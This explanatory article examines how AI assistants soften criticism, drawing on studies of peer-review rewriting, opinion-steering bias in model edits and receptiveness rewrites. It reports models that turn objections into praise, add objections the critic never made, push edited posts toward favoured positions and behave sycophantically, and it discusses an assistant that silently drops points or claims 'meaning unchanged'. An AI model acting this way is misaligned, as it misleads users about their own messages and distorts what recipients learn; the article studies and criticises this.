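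Journalists can partly remedy false balance by reporting both views and saying where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. Koehler notes that the BBC and the American broadcaster NPR have adopted such rules. There is some evidence that this works. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes an experiment in which participants gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasized the expert consensus. But Koehler's participants had exact figures and still gave the opposing comments too much weight, so the remedy probably reduces the problem without removing it.

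#### Keeping the verdict

*Fair balance* adds strengths that the critic accepts and keeps the verdict. The following versions both mention something good about the satisfaction figure:

| Type of balance | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| Fair, if the manager agrees | "The 94% figure is correct for the customers who stayed. As a measure of customer satisfaction it is meaningless, because it excludes everyone who cancelled." |
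| False | "The 94% figure has strengths and weaknesses. It captures the views of current customers but could say more about former ones." |

The fair version mentions a real strength, but doing so limits the word "meaningless" to one use of the figure, which the manager may not want. An assistant can't settle this by checking the arithmetic, because it depends on whether the manager accepts the concession.

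Counting the words on each side doesn't show whether a rewrite is fair either. A note could spend five sentences on a report's strengths and one on its fatal flaw and still be fair, as long as the report's author finishes the note knowing that the report can't go out.

A rewrite can also falsely balance blame. An assistant might add "I could have been clearer about what the board needed," although the manager admitted no fault, and the author could well take this as an admission of responsibility. Similarly, a tenant who has written to a landlord four times about broken heating might get back a draft that says "We've both found it hard to communicate about this." The landlord could then cite the letter as evidence that the delay was partly the tenant's fault.

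### Edits that push opinions in one direction

Heavy AI use was associated with more neutral essays in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, while Röttger and colleagues found a drift toward stronger opinions. An edit can also favor one side of an issue, regardless of the writer's own position. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families for this bias.

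In the part of the study closest to rewriting a complaint, the models edited real Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They were asked to improve the post, polish it or make it more engaging, with a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning.

The researchers scored the opinion in each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), using five programs that compared the post with others of known stance. They defined the bias of an edit as the rewritten opinion minus the original opinion:

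β = y − x

A rewrite that raises a post's score by 0.10 has a bias of +0.10, whether it weakens opposition (from x = 0.20 in the original to y = 0.30 in the rewrite) or strengthens support (from 0.80 to 0.90). The main analysis included only rewrites that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, so a user could easily overlook these changes.

Gemma 3 12B, the model the researchers examined most closely, introduced a statistically significant bias on all six topics, pushing posts toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism. Most of the other models showed similar patterns, as did a second task in which models turned single-sentence arguments into posts. A summary of the research, University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, lists gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism among the positions the models favored. The models pushed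 against atheism and the death penalty.

A model's stated opinion is a poor predictor of the bias in its edits. The correlation between the two was 0.41, so differences in stated opinion accounted for only about 17% of the differences in bias. The models' stated opinions of atheism were favorable, for example, but their edits shifted posts against it.

#### How false balance differs from a lean

Tsirtsis and colleagues also use a simple formula for what a model does to an opinion, and it helps to separate false balance from favoring one side:

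y = m · x + (1 − m) · ν

Here ν is the opinion that the model treats as neutral, and m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the writer's opinion remains after the rewrite. Suppose m is 0.8, one writer is strongly against a policy (x = 0.10), and another is strongly in favor (x = 0.90).

| Neutral point | Opponent's post | Supporter's post | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 0.5, halfway between the sides | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.90 → 0.82 | 0 |
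| ν = 0.8, on the supporters' side | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.90 → 0.88 | +0.06 |

With a neutral point of 0.5, both writers sound more moderate, as they would under false balance. The average bias is zero, so averaging over all posts would hide the problem. With a neutral point of 0.8, the opponent's post, which criticizes what the model favors, moves by 0.14, while the supporter's moves by only 0.02. Real edits don't follow such a simple linear pattern, and some make the favored side's posts even stronger.

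The scores come from programs, and the researchers didn't check them with human readers. A score shows how closely a post resembles typical posts for or against something, so an edit that changed only the style might change the score slightly. But the biases shifted in predictable directions when the researchers gave the models an ideological viewpoint, which suggests that the scores reflect real differences in opinion.

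#### Small shifts that add up

Small shifts in the same direction can add up as people influence one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated social networks in which each person repeatedly adjusts their opinion toward the posts they read, some of which a model has edited. The average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the average bias of a single round of edits. This result is mathematical, and nobody has measured such an effect on a real network.

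If fifty employees use the same assistant to complain about a new policy, and it makes each complaint slightly milder, the director who reads them will underestimate how strongly the staff object, even though each employee might consider their own rewrite close enough.

The instructions that a company gives a model can also make it favor one side. Researchers recreated a feature on the social network X in which the model Grok adds context to other people's posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than it supported posts defending abortion rights. The researchers traced the difference to one instruction, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, the imbalance was no longer statistically significant. Adding context isn't the same as rewriting, but an employer that offers its staff an assistant for writing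 complaints also controls its instructions.

### The dispute over tone policing

Even a rewrite that favors nobody raises the question of whether critics should have to be polite at all. *Tone policing* means responding to the manner of a complaint while neglecting its content. Suppose a director wrote the board report, and a trainee writes, "You left out everyone who cancelled. Did you think nobody would notice?" The director replies, "I'm happy to discuss this when you can raise it respectfully." They end up discussing the trainee's manners, and the 94% figure goes to the board unchanged.

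Critics of such replies argue that demands for civility fall hardest on people with less power. The director can decide what counts as respectful and refuse to answer until the trainee complies, but the trainee can't do the same to the director. People in weaker positions have often softened their words already, like the first officers who only hinted at dangers, and a further demand for politeness requires them to hide still more. They also have the extra work of sounding calm about their grievance.

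Anger may also get results that politeness doesn't. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a customer complaining to a company "plagued by bureaucracy" may get through only with very strong wording. They didn't test this, but a polite complaint could plausibly wait in a queue while an angry one goes to a supervisor.

The case for civility is that it gets criticism heard. Experiments by Van't Riet and colleagues suggest that anger can make a message less persuasive when it seems inappropriate. Rudeness also gives the recipient something to discuss other than the complaint. If the trainee had written only "The 94% figure leaves out everyone who cancelled," the director would have had to discuss the figure or visibly avoid it.

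Civility can also protect the weaker party. In the original board note, the manager criticizing a colleague's report can keep it from the board, and the colleague may be unable to object to the insult. Telling the manager to drop "Did you even look at this data?" places no burden on anyone with less power.

Röttger and colleagues provide evidence that both sides can use. In one of their studies, 802 readers each received 20 pence and could send some of it to the writer of a political paragraph. The writer would receive triple the amount sent and might return part of it. Readers sent 1.56 pence more on average when AI had helped with the paragraph. In another study, with 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs were also more persuasive. Defenders of civility can point out that an assistant may get people to listen to someone whose own writing would have put them off.

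But readers of AI-assisted paragraphs also thought that the writers were better educated, had higher incomes and were more likely to be native English speakers. The gain in trust was 2.49 pence when AI had greatly changed how readers saw the writer, and only 0.58 pence when it had changed their view little. So a complaint may get a better hearing partly because it seems to come from somebody more privileged. That helps the sender but doesn't remove the reader's prejudice, and people who complain in their own words may still suffer from it. Most writers in the main study disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their emotions or background. The texts were political paragraphs read by strangers, so the effect on a complaint to a director could differ.

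A trainee who once needed an evening to calm down and rewrite a message can now get a civil version from an AI assistant in seconds. This weakens the objection that civility is extra work, and it may also make directors less patient with anyone who still sends an angry message. There is no good evidence yet on whether this is happening.

Much of the disagreement is about who decides whether to soften a complaint. A trainee who chooses a calmer version so that the director can't change the subject is making a tactical choice about their own complaint. If the company's complaints system instead automatically calms every message before delivery, the trainee has no choice and the director never learns how angry the staff are. An assistant that softens a complaint when the user asked only for a spelling check takes away the same choice on a smaller scale.

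A model may also have trouble writing bluntly for users who want to stay blunt. Nguyen and colleagues asked a version of Qwen 3 to rewrite model-written emails to score 1 out of 7 for both empathy and formality. It failed until the researchers showed it curt, informal emails that people had written.

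## Experiments in which AI softened reviews and arguments

A few research teams have asked models to do almost exactly what the manager would ask of an assistant. In some experiments the model replaced the critic's words. In others it added encouragement below the critic's words, or gave advice to the critic, who then did the rewriting. The risks differ because an author who still receives the critic's own words can find every objection in them.

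Much of this work concerns peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers before a conference or journal accepts them. Reviews consist largely of objections, some of them rude.

### Replacing harsh sentences in reviews

*Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (Luo, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) sorts harsh review sentences into four types: emotive comments, personal attacks, excessive negativity, and criticism that the paper's authors can't use. One of its emotive examples, "Did the authors even read the submission guidelines?", resembles the opening of the board note.

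They gave GPT-3.5, now a very old model, 35 of these sentences and told it to keep the original critique, make the tone friendlier, more professional and more encouraging, and change as little as possible. Human evaluators preferred the new version in 28 cases, or 80%. The examples in the paper show what they were choosing between:

| Reviewer's sentence | GPT-3.5's version | Preferred | Effect on the substance |
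|---|---|---|---|
| "I find this assumption absurd." | "I respectfully disagree with this assumption." | New | An untenable assumption becomes a difference of opinion |
| The novelty "is incremental" | "incremental novelty, which is a positive aspect of the study" | Original | The objection becomes praise |
| Notation and definitions are "wrong and confusing" | They "could benefit from clarification and correction" | New | An error becomes a possible improvement |
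| "the paper needs serious rewriting" | "it would benefit from a thorough revision" | New | A demand becomes a suggestion |

The evaluators noticed when the meaning was reversed, but they accepted the three milder losses. They were mainly judging whether each new version was less toxic, and a sentence can become less toxic by becoming less critical. The 80% therefore measures how often people liked the result, and is weaker evidence of how often the critique survived.

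GPT-3.5 did worst with vague complaints. It changed "Major baselines are missing" to say that the paper "would benefit from including major baselines". (Baselines are existing methods that researchers compare with a new one.) The evaluator found this more polite but no more constructive. Luo and colleagues conclude that making such a comment constructive is almost impossible without reading the paper, and that a model should instead remind the reviewer to say more. If the manager had written only "The satisfaction figure is useless", an assistant couldn't have known about the customers who cancelled, so it would have had to ask for a reason or make one up.

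Their definition of toxicity is too broad to guide what an assistant should remove. They count "This paper cannot be revised so as to be suitable for our journal" as excessively negative, but an editor needs to hear that verdict, just as the report's author needs to hear that the report can't go to the board.

The people who labeled the sentences did, however, agree on a useful test for single words. One of them pointed out that deleting "just" from a sarcastic question left the criticism unchanged, while deleting "any" from "The authors lack any clear discussion" would weaken it. They agreed to treat words like "any" as assertive, not toxic. In the board note, the assistant can cut "even" from "Did you even look at this data?" but has to keep "every" in "You left out every customer who cancelled", because without it the author might think only some of those customers were missing.

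### Adding encouragement to an intact critique

*Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (Yang, Uhde and colleagues, 2025) tested adding encouragement to criticism while leaving the criticism unchanged. In the experiment, 137 people wrote a cover letter for a social media job. A few days later, each person read a harsh critique of their letter, written by GPT-4, and then revised the letter. About half also saw some 50 words of encouragement below the critique. GPT-4 wrote this too, and was instructed to look for a benefit or a lesson in the criticism.

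The researchers also told each person that the letter had scored either 4 or 2 out of 5. They assigned these scores at random to separate the effect of a bad score from that of a bad letter.

| Average rating | Critique alone | Critique and positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| How positive the feedback felt (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Fairness of the feedback (1–7) | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Fairness of the reviewer (1–7) | 5.2 | 5.8 |
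| People's own rating of their revision (1–7) | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Independent raters' score for the revised letter (4–20) | 13.1 | 13.3 |

The summary made people feel better about the feedback and the reviewer, though the last difference in the table could be due to chance. People who got the summary thought they had revised better, but the raters saw no improvement. The encouragement may have given them some false confidence.

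People who received the low score felt worse but changed more of their letters. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, their revisions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the first draft, compared with 0.87 for people with the high score. The extra changes didn't produce measurably better letters, and everybody had to add at least about 30 words, which forced some revision. Still, a score of 2 out of 5 states severity plainly, and it moved people to act where the kind words did not. The researchers found no sign that the summary canceled this effect, although a study of this size could have missed a small one.

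Adding text risks contradiction. In the example that Yang and colleagues print, the critique says the applicant shows "a fundamental misunderstanding of the job's nature", while the summary calls the same letter "a promising foundation". An applicant could reasonably wonder which to believe, but can see the conflict because both statements are on the page.

Replacing the original criticism with a softened version hides such conflicts. If an assistant leaves the board note intact and adds "The report is nearly ready," the author will notice that this doesn't fit with "meaningless" and can ask the manager about it. If the assistant instead replaces the note with a version that doesn't mention the chart, the author won't know that the manager objected to it.

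When an assistant adds text, the user should check whether each new statement is true and whether it undercuts the criticism. When the assistant replaces text, the user also has to check that every objection is still there and as serious as before.

Adding warmth isn't enough, though, because it leaves the insults in place. One participant said they had "completely ignored the rudest parts" of the critique, and another felt attacked and changed only a few things. A manager who asks for a kinder note wants "Did you even look at this data?" removed. The safest edit is to delete that question, leave the other sentences as they are and add any warmth around them.

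### Advising the critic

An assistant can also point out problems and let the critic fix them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of this approach at ICLR 2025. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a review together with the paper and privately suggested how the reviewer might improve vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it not to propose new criticisms. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and only they could change the review.

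The system sent suggestions on 18,946 reviews. Reviewers updated 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. Updated reviews grew by an average of 80 words, but more diligent reviewers may have been more likely to update. It is fairer to compare all the reviews the researchers randomly selected for feedback, which grew by an average of 21 words, with those in the control group, which grew by 7.

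Two AI researchers then compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The sample was favorable, because all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, while reviewers across the whole trial adopted about 18%.

Nobody compared the reviews objection by objection. The best available evidence is the average change in reviewers' scores and the conference's acceptance rate, neither of which differed significantly between the two groups. This suggests that verdicts didn't soften overall, but a reviewer can weaken the text of a review without changing the score.

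Two of the published examples show how reviewers responded to the advice. One had called an assumption "strong". Prompted by the system to explain why that was a problem, the reviewer added details and references but described the assumption as "an avenue for future work", which made the comment more specific but also milder. Another had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system's feedback cited a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

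The reviewers made these changes themselves, and they were entitled to change their minds. If a model had made them on its own, the first would have diluted the criticism and the second would have replaced the critic's question with the model's. An assistant could likewise leave the decision about the board note to its writer by asking, "Do you want the report held back for the chart as well, or only for the figure?"

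The trial provides less evidence about tone. Most of the suggestions were to make criticism more specific, and none of the five groups into which the researchers sorted the suggestions was about rudeness. The paper authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected to receive feedback, possibly because clearer objections are easier to answer.

### Rules that allow only polishing

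Conferences and journals have had to decide whether reviewers may use AI in this way at all. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, read the rules of 63 conferences on AI and related fields and 48 medical journals in May 2026:

| Rule for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| AI forbidden | 13 | 28 |
| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
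| No rule | 17 | 1 |
| Venue runs its own AI-assisted reviewing | 1 | 1 |

Publishers that forbid AI usually do so because uploading an unpublished paper may breach its confidentiality and because a reviewer should be accountable for the judgment in a review. The conferences that allow some uses mostly allow help with language, which lets reviewers write more clearly without leaving the judgment to AI. Of the 18 journals that allow some uses, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the paper.

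A rule that permits polishing but forbids AI-written content depends on separating tone from substance, as softening does. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether software could tell polished reviews from AI-written ones. They had models polish 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed, and write new reviews of the same papers. They then ran five detection programs on the results.

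The two best detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, caught nearly all the reviews that a model had written without human input. But in the harder of two tests they also labeled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished human reviews as AI-generated. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, an error rate of 3% could mean 2,250 false accusations. A complete ban would be hard to enforce, since Pangram classified about three-quarters of the polished reviews as human. The findings also cast doubt on the estimate that AI generated 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, because the detector may have counted human reviews that a model had only helped with.

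The models sometimes added new content to the reviews they were polishing. They were more likely to do this when the prompt included the paper, didn't explicitly tell them to preserve the technical content, or set a word limit above the length of the draft. In one example, the reviewer wrote that some results "look good, but I'm not an expert in this area". The excerpt from the "polished" version begins with a decision to reject the paper, says the experiments aren't convincing and asks for more detailed studies.

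A manager creates the first of these conditions by attaching the whole report and asking for a kinder note. The assistant might read the report, notice that the survey had few respondents, and add that objection to the note as if it were the manager's.

Saha and colleagues used another model, Gemini, to find additions of this kind, and it matched human judgments on 88% of 50 test pairs. They asked it only whether the polished review contained anything new, so a review that had lost an objection, or had turned "wrong" into "could be clearer", would have passed. The detectors wouldn't catch these changes either, because they estimate who wrote a text, not whether it makes the same case as an earlier draft. A reviewer could follow the rule, pass the detector and still submit a milder review than intended.

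### Politer messages in political arguments

Outside peer review, researchers have mostly studied people who disagree about politics. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues had 1,574 Americans chat online about gun laws in October 2022, each with someone who disagreed. In some chats, GPT-3 helped one of the two people. At every other turn, it offered three rewrites of the message that person was about to send. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that the other view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The user could send any of them, edit them or keep the original.

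Users accepted a suggestion two-thirds of the time. Their chat partners benefited most. If the user had received at least one suggestion, the partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without AI did. Partners were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect political opponents, and about 6 points more in chats that lasted long enough for four suggestions. Neither side's opinions on guns changed more than in chats without AI. The researchers found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again almost three months later.

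To check that the suggestions hadn't changed the content, Argyle and colleagues grouped the messages by topic and found the same mix of topics before and after. This is a very loose test, because a message can be weakened without changing its topic. The new versions contained more hedges and expressions of agreement than the originals, so some users may have sounded less committed than they were. Users chose those versions themselves, which is some protection, but Röttger and colleagues found that people seldom correct a draft that AI has written for them.

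#### Showing receptiveness

Later studies aimed at receptiveness, which means showing willingness to engage with an opposing view while still disagreeing with it. In *Promoting Constructive Deliberation*, Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan (2024) had GPT-4 reword about 2,000 Reddit replies that disagreed with another user's comment, using one of six strategies each time: hedging, acknowledging the other view, asking about it or repeating it back, pointing to common ground, saying thank you, or stating any agreement. The researchers left out the most toxic replies because GPT-4 could rarely reword them without substantially changing their meaning.

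Crowd workers rated the rewritten versions of 75 replies as more receptive than the originals, and the improvement was larger for more toxic replies. The six strategies also worked better than a general instruction to be receptive.

To check whether the replies preserved the original meaning, the researchers used a program that detects contradictions between two texts. It flagged between 1.3% and 2.8% of the replies for each strategy, and 5% of those written with the general instruction. Hedging had the lowest rate of the six, but the program couldn't detect that hedges weakened a claim, since "may be meaningless" doesn't contradict "is meaningless". Hedges also appeared in many replies for which the researchers had requested a different strategy. Kambhatla and colleagues acknowledge that the most receptive version of a reply may not be the most faithful one.

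*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent study and the closest to personal criticism. It used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected posts whose most popular comment said yes, and told GPT-5.6 Terra to make that comment more receptive without changing the verdict. The rewritten comment kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases.

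That result is much better than the old GPT-3.5 examples would suggest, and it shows that a current model can be kinder without switching sides. But the verdict here is a yes or a no, so a rewrite that dropped two of a commenter's three reasons, or changed "completely wrong" to "partly wrong", would presumably still count as a success. The method also relies partly on hedging. If an assistant did equally well on the board note by this measure, the author would nearly always learn that the report had failed, but might not learn about the chart.

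In a preregistered experiment, 200 people compared original replies with more receptive versions. They rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, thought the person who had asked would be more likely to listen, and were more willing to seek advice from the writer. The pattern was similar among participants who agreed that the asker had been in the wrong, so sympathy with the asker doesn't explain it. All the participants were bystanders, though, so the experiment didn't test whether people in the wrong would listen.

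When a model had written the original reply, the receptive version gained only 0.13 points. Model-written replies are usually civil already, so there was probably little harshness to remove. A user who asks an assistant to soften the same message again may gain equally little, and each rewrite risks losing an objection.

Isley and colleagues also studied models giving their own advice. Simply telling the models to be more receptive could make them defer more to the user's view. When the researchers first anchored a model to its independent judgment, it became much more receptive without deferring more. An assistant softening someone else's criticism could similarly establish the critic's objections and their severity before changing the tone.

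### When recipients know or suspect that AI was involved

There is very little evidence on how people react to criticism they know AI has polished. Reviewers at ICLR 2025 knew that AI had written the comments on their reviews, and about a quarter of them revised anyway. But those comments were private, optional suggestions with no human critic behind them.

Yang and colleagues didn't tell participants who had written their critiques, and later asked them to guess. They report that 26% named ChatGPT, although the 26 people they count would be only 19% of all participants. Either way, most people didn't recognize criticism written entirely by a model, so they may be even less likely to notice that a model has polished a colleague's note. The researchers recommend that anyone using such a system outside an experiment tell recipients about AI's role.

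None of these experiments gave the same AI-polished criticism both to people who knew about the AI and to people who didn't. If knowing matters, it probably matters most for the warm parts, because "I know you can get it there by Friday" encourages the author only if they believe the manager meant it. The author can check whether the 94% figure leaves out customers who cancelled, no matter who worded the criticism.

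## What the assistant should do, step by step

An assistant can avoid most dilution by listing the points in a criticism before changing any wording, then checking the new version against the list. The procedure proposed here has six steps. Experiments support several of them, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave, and both include rules that bear on softening criticism. OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026, and it now rests on five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The more detailed wording of the October 2025 edition is therefore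 still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants, although applying such general rules to softened criticism takes some inference.

### Step 1: List what the criticism says

The assistant lists every objection with its reason, severity and certainty, and every demand with its conditions. For the board note, it lists the three objections and the demand about Friday, which depends only on the figure.

The assistant should make its list before it writes the draft. Isley and colleagues had some success with a similar order when models gave their own advice. If the assistant instead wrote "You might include cancelled customers for a fuller picture" first, it could then list the point as a mild suggestion, find it in the draft and see nothing wrong.

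The demands in the note are meant for the report's author, which matters if the assistant can open files or send email. Under OpenAI's Spec (2025), quoted text has no authority over the model. The assistant therefore should not treat "until the figure is redone" as a reason to open the spreadsheet and redo the figure.

### Step 2: Decide what the user wants changed

The assistant should ask a question only if the request could be read in ways that would produce different messages and the context doesn't make clear which one the user means. "Make it kinder" rarely needs a question, but "make it more balanced" might, because it can mean a calmer tone, added strengths or equal weight for both sides.

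Even then, asking may not be the best choice. When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions when appropriate. For the board note, the safe guess is the calmer version, because it keeps the manager's position without inventing anything.

A rough calculation shows why guessing openly often works better. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the assistant has picked the wrong reading, and that the manager would lose an hour by sending the wrong message. If the manager would overlook the mistake half the time, going ahead without comment wastes an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes. If a line under the draft, such as "I made it calmer but didn't add any praise", cuts the chance of overlooking the mistake to 5%, the average falls to 0.2 × 0.05 × 60 = 0.6 minutes, which is less than the minute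 or so that a question might take.

The numbers are invented, but they also show when asking is better. If the assistant sends the email itself, the manager can't catch the mistake first, so the average time lost rises to 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes and a one-minute question is well worth asking.

### Step 3: Remove insults and guesses about motive

The assistant should cut "Did you even look at this data?" because it has no substance. If the manager had written "You were obviously hoping nobody would notice", the assistant should cut that too. The manager can't know what the author was thinking, and the author could dispute the guess and never address the figure.

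When the assistant cuts a guess, it should keep the facts behind it. If the manager had written "You did this last quarter too, so you clearly don't care", the assistant would cut the second half and keep the first, because a repeated mistake is a separate and more serious objection. The assistant should also keep an accusation of misconduct, such as "You made this number up", even if deleting it would seem kinder, because it alleges something specific and may be the most serious objection in the message.

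### Step 4: Rewrite with wording that keeps the substance

The assistant can now soften the note with reasons, respect and plain statements of severity, which are safer than hedges and hints:

> "The report has three problems, and I'll start with the most serious. The 94% satisfaction figure is meaningless at the moment because it leaves out every customer who cancelled. The chart starts at 80, which hides the fall since March. The report also has no cost estimate. I know this leaves you little time, but the report can't go to the board on Friday unless you redo the figure."

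The first sentence replaces the insult. It gives the author the number of problems to look for, and "the most serious" puts into words what the manager's anger might have conveyed. The word "problems" is deliberate because "thoughts" or "suggestions" would make all three sound optional.

The assistant should keep "meaningless" because it conveys much of the objection's severity. "Misleading" would lower the objection from a 3 to a 2, and "incomplete" would lower it to a 1. "Meaningless" is harsh, but it describes a number, not a person. If the manager dislikes the word, "unusable" would keep the objection at a 3. "At the moment" makes the verdict easier to hear without weakening it, because the manager's demand already implies that the author can replace the figure. "Every" and the reason after "because" also have to stay.

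"You left out" has become "it leaves out". The author knows who calculated the figure, so the change removes no information they need. If the note were also going to a director who needed to know who was responsible, the original wording would be better.

The assistant leaves the chart sentence exactly as the manager wrote it, because it was already civil and rewording it could lose something. It adds "also" to the point about the cost estimate and states no consequence, which keeps that point at 1.

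In the last sentence, the assistant acknowledges the imposition before making the demand. Ken, one of the students Treglia interviewed, felt that a "but" cancels whatever comes before it. If he is right, a "but" here would cancel the sympathy and leave the demand intact. "Until you redo the figure" also makes clear who has to do the work, which the original only implied.

The rewrite contains no praise, because the manager gave none, and no apology, because readers can take regret as a sign of responsibility. An offer of help would make it warmer but would also commit the manager's time, so the assistant should suggest one separately instead of adding it to the rewrite.

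### Step 5: Compare the result with the list

The assistant then looks for each entry on the list in the new version:

| Entry | Wording in the faithful version | Severity before | Severity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 94% figure is invalid | "meaningless at the moment, because it leaves out every customer who cancelled" | 3 | 3 |
| The chart is misleading | "starts at 80, which hides the fall since March" | 2 | 2 |
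| The cost estimate is missing | "There is also no cost estimate" | 1 | 1 |
| The report stays back on Friday until the figure is right | "can't go to the board on Friday until you redo the figure" | 3 | 3 |

The assistant also has to trace each statement in the rewrite back to the list, to catch anything it added. For example, "I know this leaves you little time" isn't in the note. It is a fair inference, since Friday is less than a week away, and it doesn't excuse the faults the way "I know how little time you had" did.

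If the comparison turns up a loss that nobody asked for, the assistant should repair the draft, not just report the loss.

### Step 6: Tell the user what changed, briefly

For the faithful version, the assistant only needs to tell the manager, "I added the remark about the short deadline." The author could quote that remark when asking for an extension, so the manager should know it is there. The assistant needn't mention removing the insult, because the manager asked for that.

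Omissions and weakened wording matter more than additions, because a user can see an added sentence but not a missing one. An honest summary of the changes in the diluted board note would be "I left out the chart, made the figure sound like a minor gap and turned your condition about Friday into a suggestion." A manager who had asked only for kindness would not accept that, so an assistant that has to write such a summary should go back to step 4.

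### The user's message and the assistant's claims about it

The softened note is the manager's speech, even if the assistant chose most of the words, so the manager is free to send a one-sided note and the assistant can write it without lying. For example, OpenAI wants its models to fulfill a request to argue that cities should limit buildings to three stories. Anthropic applies its honesty standards to Claude's sincere assertions and doesn't count persuasive writing a user requested as lying. But if the assistant writes "I kept all your points" under the draft, it is making its own claim.

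The assistant's own claim has to be true. The section on lying in OpenAI's Spec includes deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. An assistant that knowingly drops the chart and returns the draft without comment does something very similar, because a user who asked only for a new tone will assume the substance is intact. Users can override this default, but only explicitly, and "make it kinder" isn't an instruction to conceal anything.

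Anthropic sets a stricter standard. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes the passage that forbids Claude even white lies, such as telling someone that you love a gift you dislike. Honesty is not one of the constitution's absolute limits, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) still allows Claude to choose what to emphasize and to frame things with compassion, as long as it doesn't mislead. Claude could therefore break the news about the figure gently, but couldn't tell the manager "This makes the same case" about a draft that had lost an objection.

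An assistant should avoid saying "The meaning is unchanged" even when it has softened the criticism well. If Alpert is right that every rephrasing changes the meaning, that sentence is never strictly true. The manager also can't easily check it. "All three objections and the Friday condition are still there" is a narrower claim that the manager can verify in a few seconds.

Rules against sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, apply less directly to softening. The easiest way to please a user who wants a kinder note may be to write an extremely kind one, and the new Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". But praise for the report's author doesn't flatter the user, so a model could follow a narrow rule against sycophancy and still write "You've put together a thoughtful report." The broader value of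 being faithful to what the user means would rule that out.

An assistant can also misapply objectivity. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new Spec leaves most matters of style to people's preferences but keeps objectivity as a default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one just from what it thinks they would like to hear. That is sensible for the model's own answers, but applying it to the board note would add the author's side and produce false balance. The manager has already taken a position in writing, so the assistant doesn't have to infer one.

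Models don't always follow these rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively sycophantic, although the Spec discouraged this. The rules also leave much open. Mowshowitz argues that many of the new Spec's examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

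### Hard cases

#### The user wants an objection dropped

Suppose the manager adds, "Leave out the chart." The manager may plan to raise it in person, or may think three faults are too many for one message. The criticism is the manager's, so the assistant should cut the sentence about the chart. But the author may take the silence as approval, as the student Bart did with his unmarked paragraphs, and the board may then see a chart that hides a fall.

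If the manager might have overlooked this, the assistant can reasonably make one remark, such as "The chart may now go to the board as it is." After that, the manager's decision stands. Mowshowitz quotes a similar example from the new Spec, about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can help the user reflect, but it must not treat what it predicts the user might eventually decide as already decided. An assistant that kept the chart in because the manager might regret leaving it out would make that mistake.

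After making the cut, the assistant also has to change "three problems" to "two problems" in the rest of the note. It mustn't add "Everything else looks good", because that would turn an omission into a false statement.

#### Balance would require praise the user doesn't hold

A manager who asks for "something positive at the start" may have no particular strength in mind. The assistant should not add a stock compliment in that case. Many readers would recognize it as courtesy, but some would believe it, and the person being criticized could quote it at the next appraisal.

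If the assistant has the report, it can suggest specific praise, such as for the clear survey questions, and let the manager decide whether to include it. If it has only the note, it can leave a marked gap, "[one thing you liked]", or write something warm that makes no claim about the report's quality. If the manager says, "I didn't like the layout, but tell her I did," the assistant can reasonably write that white lie, because it is the manager's own and the layout is a minor matter. The assistant shouldn't invent a compliment itself, because the manager might then give false praise without knowing it.

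#### Someone else wrote the criticism

An editor might ask an assistant to soften a reviewer's report before the paper's author sees it. Editors have good reason to remove abuse, which the author shouldn't have to read. But the reviewer hasn't agreed to the new wording, and the author will believe the reviewer wrote it.

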